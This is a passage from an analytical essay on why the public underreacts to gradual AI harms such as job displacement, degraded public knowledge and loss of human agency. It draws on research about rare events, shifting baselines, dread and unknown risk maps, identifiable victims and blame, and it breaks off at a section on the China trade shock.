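The first option was always worth slightly more on average. Only the difference in the second row was small enough to plausibly be due to chance. The third row is the most relevant to neglected danger. Among students who read that they had a 10 per cent chance of losing 32 points, 36 per cent took that gamble rather than accept a certain loss of 3, compared with 72 per cent of those who learned by clicking.

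This happened largely because the students stopped clicking early. The median student sampled only 15 outcomes from the two buttons together, and a short sample often contains few rare events or none. In the third gamble, 12 students saw the large loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 chose to risk it. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six risked it. The students also gave more weight to recent outcomes. The later half of a student's sample predicted 75 per cent of final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier half.

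It is not clear how much of this is a psychological bias. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) recount an objection by Fox and Hadar, who suggested that the gap comes from sampling error. A student who has never seen the large loss may be reasoning well from the little she has seen. If so, she needs more data, and a more vivid warning would help only by telling her something she didn't know.

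The results also complicate Weber's claim that experience is more effective at raising concern, because the students who read a description were more cautious about the large loss. Her answer is that experience affects people strongly, whether it alarms or reassures them. It usually reassures them because rare disasters usually don't happen, but people overreact just after one has. She gives the example of childhood vaccination. Parents who read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards may refuse the vaccine, while a doctor who remembers thousands of uneventful injections is rightly calm about the risk and recommends it.

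Most importantly, the odds behind each button never changed, so the experiment shows how people can miss a rare event but not how they miss a steady deterioration. The finding still matters if a slow-developing catastrophic risk has a threshold that nobody has yet crossed.

### A trend hidden by noise

People can miss a steady deterioration even if they have no psychological bias. Suppose annual layoffs in a town rise by an average of 10 people a year, but also fluctuate at random with a standard deviation of 100. If the fluctuations are independent from year to year, the change from one year to the next averages 10 but has a standard deviation of 100 × √2, or about 141.

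The trend adds only 1 unit between last year and this year, which is small compared with 14, so this year has about a 53 per cent chance of looking worse than last year. The chance rises to 76 per cent when this year is compared with ten years ago, and to 92 per cent when it is compared with 20 years ago.

A resident who asks herself each January whether things have got worse will answer "no" almost half the time, and she will be right about the two years she is comparing. Her mistake is to conclude that there is no trend. She would be more likely to notice it if she compared this year with one two decades ago, but she would have to remember that year accurately. A clerk with figures for all 21 years could detect the trend much more easily. A straight line fitted to those figures would typically show a rise of about 1 unit a year with a standard error of 0.36, which is good evidence of a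 real increase.

The example depends on the ratio of noise to trend. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 10, this year would look worse than last year 76 per cent of the time, and the resident would soon notice. Gradual harms are therefore hardest to notice where what they affect already varies a lot and nobody has kept records.

### Shifting baselines

Even people who compare the present with "normal" may miss a trend, because their idea of normal changes as conditions slowly change. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this shifting baseline in 1995. If each generation of researchers judges fish stocks against those it found at the start of its career, each will see only a modest decline, even when the total loss over a century is enormous.

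Baselines can also shift within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets about weather from each county each week and compared these counts with local temperatures, including how far temperatures in earlier years had departed from those of 1981–1990.

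People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season. But after more than five straight years of unusually cold spells at the same time of year, people in a county no longer tweeted more about them. Unusual heat in humid places seemed to lose its novelty even faster, though Moore and colleagues could estimate this less precisely. They concluded that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

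People might stop remarking on extreme temperatures because they have adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners. Moore and colleagues tested this by measuring the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped remarking on the weather, but it still made them unhappy, so silence about a change is poor evidence that people have adapted to it.

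Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the story that a frog in slowly heated water will stay there until it dies. They call the story apocryphal, so it isn't evidence about frogs or people. It also doesn't fit their results very well, because the frog fails to notice the heat. Moore told Kerlin, in *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, that "extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it."

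People with short memories may never notice a trend. Suppose the resident in the earlier example now compares each year with the average of the period from two to eight years before. This average is always about 5 units lower than the present trend, so she will find about 68 per cent of years worse than normal and 32 per cent better, whether the trend has lasted ten years or 50. Similarly, when Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate projections with high greenhouse gas emissions, they found that on average 26 per cent of years in this century would still feel cooler than expected.

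That projection extends a pattern from under three years of tweets to the end of the century, and people who post their location on Twitter don't represent the whole public. People may also stop mentioning hot weather without becoming less worried about climate change. Moore and colleagues say that the link between mentioning the weather and worrying about the climate is not straightforward, and that storms, floods and wildfires may remain striking for longer than average temperatures do.

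### The finite pool of worry

If slow risks cause too little alarm, describing them more vividly might help, but Weber warns that this could reduce concern about other dangers. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people may have only a limited capacity for worry.

Her main evidence is an experiment in which Argentine farmers made the same farming decisions twice, the second time with a forecast of unfavourable weather. They rated their worries on a scale from 0 to 10. After the forecast they worried more about the climate but less about politics, although the political situation had not changed. Farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of about −0.5 in both rounds. However, the farmers may have used the scale partly to rank their problems, in which case a lower score for politics would mean only that the weather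 had become more important by comparison.

Later research on AI has not found the same trade-off. If worry were a fixed quantity, more concern about one harm should mean less concern about another. But Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction did not consistently make people take AI's immediate harms less seriously, and in Travis M.'s survey, people who worried about one harm tended to worry about others too. Neither study directly tested Weber's hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure worry, and the survey result could arise because some people have a larger pool of worry and so worry more about everything. Still, the two studies give campaigners little reason to fear that warnings about jobs will make people forget about misinformation.

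Political attention may be limited even if people can worry about many problems at once. Governments have limited time to legislate, and voters can press them on only a few issues at a time, which may be one reason AI ranks low despite widespread concern.

People may also stop worrying too soon. Weber found that farmers concerned about global warming in the early 1990s usually changed their farming methods, protected themselves against price changes or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. She calls this the single action bias and suggests that the first step relieves the worry that prompted it. In the Argentine research, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance. This is weaker evidence, because farmers who can store grain may need insurance less. An office worker who fears automation might likewise take a course in data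 analysis, feel better and stop thinking about it, though this is speculation.

Stronger fear does not always produce better precautions. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment at a state fair in which visitors watched films about smoking and lung cancer. The most frightening film made people less willing to have an X-ray, although it also led them to smoke less.

### Doubts about two systems

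Feeling and calculation are less distinct than they sound in the theory that accompanies much of this evidence, the theory that people have an ancient mental system that feels and a newer one that calculates. A radiologist may feel alarmed at first glance by a scan, but only because of years of analytic training. Someone lying awake working out how long her savings would last without a job is calculating slowly and consciously, and is also frightened.

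Weber says that analytic reasoning is ineffective without guidance from emotion, and Loewenstein and colleagues say that feelings and judgements influence each other, so neither claims that the two systems work separately. But if each system can influence the other, the theory no longer predicts very much, because its supporters can explain indifference to a slow risk as a failure of feeling, and concern about the same risk as the result of successful analysis or vivid news coverage.

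The evidence that fear itself causes caution is also weaker than it first appears. In a card game, patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, went back to risky decks sooner after a loss than other players did. Unlike other players, they showed no physical sign of anxiety before choosing from a risky deck. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the injury could have affected the patients' choices in some way other than by reducing fear. They also mention a study in which prisoners with psychopathy did no worse at the same kind of task than other prisoners, even though earlier research had found people with psychopathy to be unusually fearless.

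People can evidently learn to fear unfamiliar and invisible things, which is a further problem for an evolutionary version of the argument. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that evolution prepared people to fear snakes and heights but not cars, smoking or global warming. Yet they also describe public alarm over Alar, a chemical used on apples, which evolution cannot have prepared anyone to fear.

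Most of the findings can be explained without assuming that the mind has two systems. The noise example is arithmetic. Small samples and the influence of recent outcomes explain much of how Hertwig and colleagues' students chose. Moore and colleagues measured what people wrote, without assuming anything about how the mind is organised. Heart rates rise as a shock approaches, whatever the explanation. The stronger claim, that people cannot become properly alarmed about a gradual harm unless they experience it or someone makes it vivid, does depend on the theory. The polls on AI and jobs are evidence against at least part of that claim, since most people who expect job losses cannot have seen many themselves.

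### Lost work, public knowledge and control

Applying these findings to AI is mostly inference, and is easiest for economic displacement. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, about three jobs in every hundred disappear each year. If the losses were random, someone with 15 close friends and colleagues would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing none of them lose a job in a given year. Over five years that chance would fall to about 10 per cent, but to notice the trend she would have to add up the cases and connect them. Real job losses are concentrated in particular firms and towns, so a few people would see many and others would see none for much longer. Employment statistics can correct these impressions, at least for jobs that existed and then disappeared.

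Epistemic degradation gives people much less to learn from. Someone who believes a fake recording or dismisses a real one, and never finds out, has no bad experience to remember. Records can't make up for this, because there is no agreed measure of public knowledge. Baselines could also shift, because a teenager who has never treated video as proof will not miss being able to. Surveys nevertheless find high concern about misinformation, perhaps because people hear about it in the news or notice other people's mistakes more easily than their own.

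Loss of agency may be the hardest of the three to learn about from experience, because each step can go well. An official who lets software draft a hundred routine decisions, and finds nothing wrong with them, has good reason to trust it with the next one. But those decisions don't show her whether her department could still overrule the software in an important dispute. Her successor, who has never drafted a decision unaided, may not see relying on the software as a loss. No survey described so far shows whether this happens, but Moore and colleagues' comparison of comment and mood suggests a way to find out. Researchers could ask people over several years how often they notice that a machine has made a decision about them, and separately how much they mind. If people stopped noticing but still minded when asked, they would have grown used to the practice without accepting it.

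## Where gradual AI harms fall on the scales of dread and the unknown

People have feared nuclear power far more than cars, even though cars kill far more people. In the 1970s psychologists began to study such differences by asking people to compare many hazards. Their method, the psychometric paradigm, places each hazard on a kind of map. If gradual AI harms fall in a part of the map that people find unalarming, that would help explain why worry about them so rarely becomes urgent.

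### Making the map

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues introduced the method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 people in Oregon, members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, to rate 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, cars, pesticides and smoking, on nine qualities. Participants rated whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or later, how well the people exposed to it understand it, how well scientists understand it, whether people can control it, and whether it is new. They also rated whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it or can think about it calmly, and how likely death is if something goes wrong.

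The researchers average the answers, which leaves a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each quality. Some columns rise and fall together. Hazards that people consider uncontrollable, for example, tend to be ones they also consider deadly. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying scores that could reproduce these patterns. With two factors, the average rating of hazard *h* on quality *q*, measured from the mean of all the hazards, is roughly

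*a*(*q*) × *F*₁(*h*) + *b*(*q*) × *F*₂(*h*)

Each hazard has two scores, *F*₁ and *F*₂, which determine its place on the map, and each quality has two weights, *a* and *b*. The researchers name each factor after the qualities that have large weights on it.

Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) contains the best-known map of perceived risk, which covers 81 hazards and 18 qualities. A hazard scores high on the dread factor if people see it as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal, catastrophic, unfairly distributed, dangerous to future generations, hard to reduce and increasing. It scores high on the unknown factor if they see it as unobservable, new, delayed, and poorly understood by scientists and by the people exposed. Neither factor includes a culprit or an identifiable victim, so the map explains alarm differently from an account based on event, agent and victim cues.

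Nuclear reactor accidents are close to the extreme of dread and fairly high on the unknown factor. Car accidents are familiar and only moderately dreaded. Asbestos, which can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it in, is above the middle on both factors. Slovic reported that dread mattered most to the public. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings mostly followed annual deaths.

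The position of asbestos on the two scales shows that people can dread a slow hazard. Delay raises a hazard's score on the unknown factor without lowering its dread score, and the belief that a risk is increasing counts towards dread. Slowness alone is therefore no reason to expect people to be calm about a gradual AI harm. A better reason to expect calm is that most people don't think such harms will kill anyone.

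### Ratings of AI

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to mapping AI on the scales of dread and the unknown. In April 2025, the researchers asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards on seven-point scales. Generative AI scored highest on the unknown factor, at 4.50, followed by sharing information on social media, at 3.56. On dread, it came fourth with 4.39, behind malware, identity theft and password theft. Participants rated its overall risk at 3.94, higher only than ordinary internet browsing.

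Carbone and colleagues place generative AI in the high-dread, high-unknown-risk part of their map. But average dread scores for all seven hazards ranged only from 3.73 to 4.73, so "high dread" means slightly above the midpoint of 4. Participants who dreaded generative AI more also tended to think it riskier (r = 0.47), but how unknown they found it was almost unrelated to how risky they thought it was (r = −0.05).

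This is a rating of a technology, and people may fear some of its effects much more than others. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, a 2026 analysis of Pew data, likewise treats AI as a whole as very new and hard to control, but it assumes this on theoretical grounds and does not test it. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to place lost work, worse public knowledge and shrinking human control on both factors, so their positions have to be inferred.

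Researchers have at least measured how risky people consider particular outcomes. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 statements on how likely the outcome was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was and how positive they felt about it. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

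*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), by the same team, compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), the team put the statements to 52 people in Germany and 60 in China, recruited through personal contacts. The table gives the ratings of personal risk.

| In ten years, AI … | German public | AI experts | Small German sample | Small Chinese sample |
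|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | 48.7 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 25.0 |
| threatens my professional future | 15.1 | −13.3 | −4.2 | 9.5 |
| makes society lazy | 38.2 | 9.5 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| controls what messages we receive | 56.4 | 65.0 | 44.4 | 35.7 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57.2 | 43.9 | 70.4 | 6.7 |
| destroys humanity | 42.3 | 30.7 | −20.8 | 14.3 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 34.7 | 19.3 | 18.4 | 3.5 |

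No statement mentions dependence on AI. The closest is that AI "makes society lazy", which the German public considered about as risky as the average statement and experts considered much less risky. The closest statement to manipulation is that AI controls what messages people receive, which experts rated as riskier than the public did. Experts saw almost as much risk in job losses as the public did, although they considered AI less risky overall.

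These comparisons are rough. About 230 members of the German public rated each statement, but only about 25 experts did, which implies a standard error of around 13 points for each expert rating. In the samples used to compare Germany with China, about a dozen people rated each statement. The statement that AI destroys humanity scored −20.8 in this small German sample and 42.3 in the large one. Brauner and colleagues advise caution about single statements in the comparison with China. The lower average risk rating in the Chinese sample is more reliable because it combines hundreds of ratings, but the participants were mostly young and well educated and do not represent either country.

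Even in the large survey, the ratings do not measure how bad an outcome would be. The German public rated the destruction of humanity as less of a personal risk than the destruction of many jobs, although the former would presumably kill them. They may have rated it lower because they thought it unlikely, but they thought it even less likely that AI would administer justice and still gave that a risk rating of 64.6. Perhaps some found extinction too far-fetched to take seriously.

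The low rating for "threatens my professional future" is easier to understand, because more than a fifth of the participants had retired.

The survey also gives some evidence that people care about losing control. Participants rated AI making political decisions at 62.8 and AI making independent decisions that affect people's lives at 52.8, both higher than job losses. However, these statements describe AI already making the decisions, and the Americans in Travis M.'s survey were less worried about ceding decisions gradually than about losing jobs. The two surveys differ in country and method, so the contrast only hints that people fear AI being in control more than they fear gradually handing control over.

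### Placing the three harms

The table below gives estimates of how the public would rate the three harms on the main qualities in Slovic's two factors. The entries are inferences, and a survey could show any of them to be wrong.

| Quality | Economic displacement | Epistemic degradation | Loss of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dread** | | | |
| Uncontrollable | High | Medium | Low at first, then high |
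| Involuntary | High | Medium | Low at first, then high |
| Fatal or catastrophic | Low | Low | Low |
| Unfairly distributed | High | Medium | Medium |
| Increasing | High | High | Medium |
| **Unknown** | | | |
| Unobservable | Medium | High | High |
| Delayed | Medium | High | High |
| New | Low | Medium | High |
| Poorly understood by science | Medium | High | High |

Economic displacement is the least unknown of the three. People have seen unemployment before, and dismissals at least are easy to notice. It should score fairly high on several dread qualities. A claims handler cannot decide whether her insurer buys software that does her job, and the company gets the savings while she bears the loss. But losing a job is rarely fatal, and a gradual decline in hiring does not affect thousands of people on one day, both of which lower the dread score.

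Epistemic degradation is harder to observe, because people who have been fooled usually don't know it. Propaganda long predates convincing synthetic video, so people might disagree about whether the harm is new. They would probably also disagree about how controllable it is, since someone can check a suspicious video before believing it but can't make her neighbours do so.

Loss of agency comes closest to the expected combination of high unknown risk and low dread, at least in its early stages. People choose to ask a machine for advice and can usually ignore it. Later they may have no practical alternative, and the harm would then consist largely of a lack of control, which is one of the main components of dread. As the harm grew, it could therefore move from a part of the map where people want little regulation to one where they want a lot. Under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, they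 might by then have less power to get it.

If these placements are right, Slovic's findings suggest that people would demand more regulation of job losses than of early losses of agency. This fits the Seismic Foundation's finding that messages about jobs were the most likely to make Americans act. But the factors do not explain why several polls find high concern about misinformation, despite its placement low on dread.

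The scales may also be poorly suited to gradual AI harms, because the original studies mostly covered hazards that injure or kill. A question about fatal consequences separates a nuclear accident from a bicycle accident, but the loss of a job and the loss of democratic government would both score low on it. Even respondents who consider the end of meaningful elections a disaster could correctly answer that it need not kill anyone.

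### Objections to the map

Averages hide most of the differences between people. Across the seven hazards that Carbone and colleagues studied, average dread and average perceived risk have a correlation of about 0.75. Among individuals rating generative AI, the correlation is 0.47, so dread accounts for only about 22 per cent of the variation in how risky they thought it was. Seven hazards are too few to put much weight on the first figure, but averaging often strengthens correlations in this way. The map may therefore help to explain why the public as a whole fears job losses more than some other harm, but not why one bookkeeper worries about AI more than her colleague does. In the large German survey, age, gender and people's readiness for technology and AI together explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in perceived risk.

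A hazard's position also depends on what else is on the list. Generative AI looks very unfamiliar beside phishing and malware, but might look less so beside genetic engineering. Changing the list can change the factors too. In the 1978 study, involuntary, delayed and new hazards scored high on one factor, and the other mainly reflected how certain an accident was to kill. In Slovic's later map, involuntariness is part of dread instead. A low dread score for gradual AI harms may mean only that people find them less frightening than nerve gas or nuclear war. Voters compare these harms with rent, hospital waiting times and crime, and losing one's livelihood might be among the most dreaded items on that list.

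The two-factor pattern does not always appear when researchers study one hazard at a time. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined Americans' views of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against both. Answers about fatal consequences, catastrophic impact and dread consistently went together, as did answers about whether the public and scientists understood the risk. But for two of the four topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

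This matters most for economic displacement, because the case for calling it dreaded rests largely on those two qualities. If they are separate from dread, the claims handler may feel powerless without feeling dread, and we could not infer what she wants from the government from Slovic's finding that dread predicts demand for regulation. Answers from the Germans in Brauner and colleagues' large survey suggest that a lack of control may matter in its own right. Asked to choose the main priority for governing AI, 45.3 per cent chose human control and supervision, followed by 13.0 per cent who chose transparency.

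## Harm without an identifiable perpetrator or victim

The scales of dread and the unknown do not measure blame. A farmer who finds dead fish in his stream will be much angrier if a factory upstream poisoned them than if a hot summer killed them, even if he loses the same number of fish. Gradual AI harms might not provoke this kind of anger because it is hard to say who caused them or whom they hurt.

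### Doers and sufferers

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues argue that people judge wrongdoing against a simple template, in which someone capable of planning and choice deliberately hurts someone capable of suffering. The more closely an event matches this template, the more wrong it seems. A change in pension rules that leaves a million widows slightly poorer matches it much less closely than a man kicking a dog does, although the rule change may do far more harm.

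Gray and colleagues also argue that when a harm has no obvious perpetrator or victim, people supply the missing one. When they see suffering that nobody obviously caused, they look for someone to blame, and some decide that God or fate must have intended it. Under this theory, people may therefore blame the wrong culprit rather than stay calm, as when workers blame trade or immigrants for jobs lost to machines.

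In a newspaper essay about global warming, reprinted on his blog in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It And I Feel Fine* (Random House, 2006), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert gave a broader list of what alarms people. He argues that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, immediate and sudden, and that global warming is none of these. He says Americans worried more about anthrax than about influenza because someone has to send anthrax on purpose, even though anthrax killed almost nobody and influenza killed at least a quarter of a million people a year. He also thinks that drivers in Los Angeles would have revolted if decades of traffic growth had arrived in a single day.

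Gilbert's examples are vivid, but he cites no experiments in the essay, and some cases don't fit his argument. Governments closed schools and shops over Covid-19 although a virus intends nothing, so a harm that is sudden and deadly enough can prompt action without a villain. Two readers objected in letters that the *Los Angeles Times* printed as *We are the villain* (2006). One wrote that Europeans paid more than twice as much for petrol, bought efficient cars and drove less. That is some evidence against a theory based on a brain that all humans share, though weaker than it looks, because European fuel taxes were high long before most people worried about the climate. The other reader thought global warming did have a villain, namely all of us, which may be true, but people find it hard to stay angry with everybody.

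Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff listed six reasons why climate change provokes only weak moral reactions in their 2012 review *Climate Change and Moral Judgement*. It is abstract and complicated, and nobody intends it. People who contribute to it defend themselves against guilt, and uncertainty about its effects leaves room for wishful thinking. Appeals to act on it tend to draw on values that matter more to liberals than to conservatives, and its victims seem distant in time and place.

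AI fits this list only in part. A manager who uses a chatbot instead of hiring a trainee has the same motive to avoid guilt as someone who flies to Spain on holiday. But some companies automate work deliberately, and the people who lose that work may live nearby.

### The identifiable victim effect

The best-known evidence that victims matter concerns the identifiable victim effect, a tendency to do more for a particular person than for unknown people in the same need. The effect is hard to test because people who learn a victim's name or age may be responding to that information rather than to the victim being a particular person. Small and Loewenstein (2003) found a way to avoid this problem in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*.

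In one experiment, students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens, and half of them then lost the money in a draw. Those who kept theirs could give some of it to one of the losers. Some drew that person's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterwards, so the only difference was whether chance had already picked the recipient. The students who already had a number gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12. In a second experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh received $5 for filling in a survey and could donate some of it towards a house for a poor family. They gave $2.93 on average if the charity had already chosen the family from a list, and $2.33 if it had yet to choose.

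If these results are right, they matter for slow harms, because most of the people whom automation will hurt have not yet been determined. But the first experiment involved only 76 decisions, and Small and Loewenstein assigned whole groups of students to one version or the other, so anything unusual about a group could have affected the result. The difference in the second experiment was of borderline statistical significance.

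Later evidence for the wider effect is poor. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) found that an appeal for one child raised more money than an appeal based on statistics about millions of people. However, Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) point out in *The elusive power of the individual victim* that the two appeals differed in several other ways. The child's appeal included a photograph, a story and an explanation of how the money would help her, while the other only listed facts.

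Hart and colleagues ran two experiments, with 924 and 1,085 Americans, in which they tried to remove such differences. They found no significant difference between appeals about one person and appeals about many. The entry on FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* in an online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the 2006 experiment, by Maier and colleagues in 2024. The attempt failed, and its results ruled out an effect that explained more than about 0.3 per cent of the variation in donations. These experiments used stories and statistics, so they do not directly refute Small and Loewenstein's finding about victims already picked by chance. But they make it unsafe to assume that presenting an individual victim makes people care much more about a problem.

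Donations are also a poor guide to what people want from governments, because a single victim may raise support for a policy less than statistics or many victims do. Hart and colleagues describe research by Iyengar, who found that Americans supported welfare more after seeing statistics about poverty than after seeing a story about one poor person. In an earlier study, Hart found that people supported climate policies more after reading about many threatened polar bears than after reading about one. A possible reason, at least for human victims, is that a single case encourages the audience to ask what the victim did wrong. Viewers who see a news story about one bookkeeper losing her job may wonder why she didn't retrain. Many people in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups already thought about their own jobs this way.

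Searches for "AI regulation" rose after Adam Raine's death, but that story included a lawsuit against a company as well as a named victim, so the rise doesn't show that a named victim is what moves people.

### A thousand employers

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome in different ways, it can be difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it.

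Suppose a town has 1,000 small firms, each with one junior post. People stay in these posts for two years on average, so about 500 fall vacant each year, and 600 school leavers apply for them. Then every firm buys software to handle its invoices, bookings and routine letters. The purchase is lawful, and any accountant would recommend it. No firm dismisses anyone, but when the junior moves on, the owner shares the remaining tasks among the older staff, and after a few years there are no junior posts left.

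The owners wanted cheaper paperwork and did not intend this harm, so it lacks the feature that, on Gray's account, makes an act look most like a wrong. But people sometimes call a harm intentional even when no one aimed to cause it. In an experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who starts a profitable programme knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. Of those who read this version, 82 per cent said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the side effect was good for the environment, only 23 per cent said that he helped it intentionally. People might therefore put some blame on an owner who knew what was happening to the town's young people and did not care.

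Each firm clearly abolished a job, but it is hard to establish which people were harmed as a result. A firm used to have a vacancy only every other year, so its decision lowers each school leaver's chance of finding work by about 1 in 1,200. Together, the thousand decisions lower it by five in six. A hundred of the 600 school leavers would have found no work anyway, and nobody knows which. A school leaver without a job therefore can't be certain that she is a victim, and she can't name the firm that would have hired her. An owner could also argue that if he had kept his junior, he would have lost customers to cheaper rivals and had to close.

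Courts have sometimes allowed claims despite such gaps in proof. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women said that a drug their mothers had taken had given them cancer, but they could not tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed them to claim from manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. But those companies were accused of selling a dangerous drug, whereas the owners in the town have not broken any rule.

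Whether the owners could have foreseen the result depends on when they acted. The first hundred to give up their juniors could not have known what the other 900 would do, but the last hundred could see that most firms had already done the same. The company that sold the software was better placed than any of the owners to foresee the result, since it knew how many firms were buying the software and what they were using it for.

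A duty is hardest to establish for the employers, who owe their own staff notice and wages but don't normally owe a stranger a job. The town's schools, its council and the national government do have duties to young people as a group, and people could reasonably blame them if they watched the vacancies disappear and did nothing. However, people usually judge an omission less harshly than an act.

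### Blame for incidents and for slow harm

Research on whom people hold responsible for AI harm has mostly dealt with simpler cases than the town's, incidents with a beginning, an end and usually someone who was hurt. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lima and colleagues, who found that people overwhelmingly blamed a system's developers or users for incidents of algorithmic harm.

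Li and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot, Waso. In one scenario, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, and half of its readers also learned that Waso recommended a recipe containing nuts. All participants then wrote in their own words who should address the potential harms of generative AI. They named regulators or government bodies in 48.9 per cent of answers, AI companies in 46.7 per cent, users in 11.6 per cent and the general public in 7.1 per cent. About 30 per cent wanted several of these groups to share the work.

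These answers are about who should fix the problem, not who caused it. People expect the fire brigade to put out fires it did not start. Some participants did give a reason that sounds like blame, such as one who wrote of the AI companies, "They built it." Others wanted governments to hold the companies to account. The wording of the question probably matters too, because David and colleagues found that Americans gave significantly more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations.

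The closing question was broad enough for participants to bring up slow harms, and a few did. They wanted a universal basic income or public retraining schemes to make up for lost jobs. But the earlier scenarios described particular uses of a chatbot. Li and colleagues deliberately left out AI's heavy use of resources because it doesn't tend to show up in single interactions. The same criterion would exclude the lost junior posts.

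One scenario comes closer to a harm caused by many people. A teacher sets an essay, and students in the class have Waso write some or all of theirs. Everyone who read the scenario thought it very likely to happen in real life, but Li and colleagues did not ask them whom they would blame if the class never learned to write.

Participants also mentioned invented facts and clumsy writing, which they could see for themselves, much more often than problems earlier in development, such as how developers had collected their data. Li and colleagues think this reflects personal experience, since 93 per cent of participants used generative AI. Those who did not use it mentioned data collection more often. If people mainly notice what appears on their screens, they could easily miss a harm such as jobs never being advertised.

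None of these studies directly tests whether spreading a harm among many firms reduces blame. Researchers could test this with a simple experiment. They would tell half the participants that one company had cut 1,000 junior jobs and the other half that 1,000 companies had each cut one, then ask everyone how angry they were and with whom.

### AI companies as culprits

Many Americans already suspect AI companies and developers. On 13–15 May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults whether these companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI for each of four purposes.

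| Purpose | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 83% | 79% | 71% |
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 77% | 75% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% | 70% | 68% | 79% |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% | 65% | 62% | 76% |

In the same poll, fewer people (65 per cent) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than thought the companies wanted to replace workers. That suspicion is common in both parties, whereas Markowitz and Shariff expected climate change to divide people by politics.

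Respondents answered yes or no to each purpose and did not rank them, though CBS News called power and the replacement of workers the top motives in its report on the poll. Most respondents also said yes to the flattering purposes. At least 46 per cent must have believed both that the companies wanted to replace workers and that they wanted to make tasks easier. Some of these people may have thought that companies make tasks easier by replacing workers. The answers about power are harder to interpret so charitably.

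Even with these reservations, the poll is strong evidence that people see someone as responsible for AI job losses. AI has a few famous companies whose executives talk in public about what their systems will be able to do, while climate change and obesity went for years without culprits of this kind. By ordinary standards, these companies are also easier to blame than the small employers, because they know roughly what customers use their products for, they profit from every sale, and some intend to automate work.

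It is less clear that people suspect these companies because of what they have caused. In the imaginary town, the software company made the change possible, but each owner decided not to hire. CBS did not ask about the motives of employers who buy AI. Real cases are even harder to trace. Konduparty mentions Jennifer Schalhoub, a freelance writer in New Jersey who lost work and believes AI might have contributed to lower demand. She is identifiable and her loss is real, but a client who stops calling may have switched to a chatbot, cut its budget or found a cheaper writer. People who have just read about a famous AI company may assume the chatbot was the cause.

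Fame is a partial guide to cause, since a company may be famous because so many people use its products. To separate fame from cause, researchers could tell people that a little-known supplier had sold the town its software. If people still blamed the best-known AI companies just as much, their blame would depend on fame rather than cause. Such a mistake would matter in practice, because strict rules for the companies that build AI models might be a good idea for other reasons but would not make a firm in the town take on another trainee.

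Suspicion of the companies hasn't made AI a leading political issue either, so the lack of a culprit cannot be the main reason that worry about jobs doesn't become urgent. Resignation may be part of the reason. In the CBS poll, 67 per cent thought government policy probably or certainly would not make sure AI was used appropriately, and voters who expect nothing from the government have little reason to press it to act.

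The lack of a clear culprit could matter more when the harm is loss of agency. Someone who lets a machine choose her route, her reading and eventually her vote gives up each decision herself and is also the one harmed. She may resent the company that made the machine, but the company did not force her to use it.

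## How people explain job loss from automation and trade

Workers usually learn that a job has gone before they learn why. A furniture factory may close because of imports from China, because a rival has bought better machines or because fewer people are buying sofas, and these causes can look much the same to its workers. This makes misattribution, or assigning a harm to the wrong cause, easy. The loss of American factory jobs since 2000 is the best-studied example, because economists have estimated how many of those jobs Chinese imports eliminated and political scientists have studied what the public blamed.

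### The China trade shock

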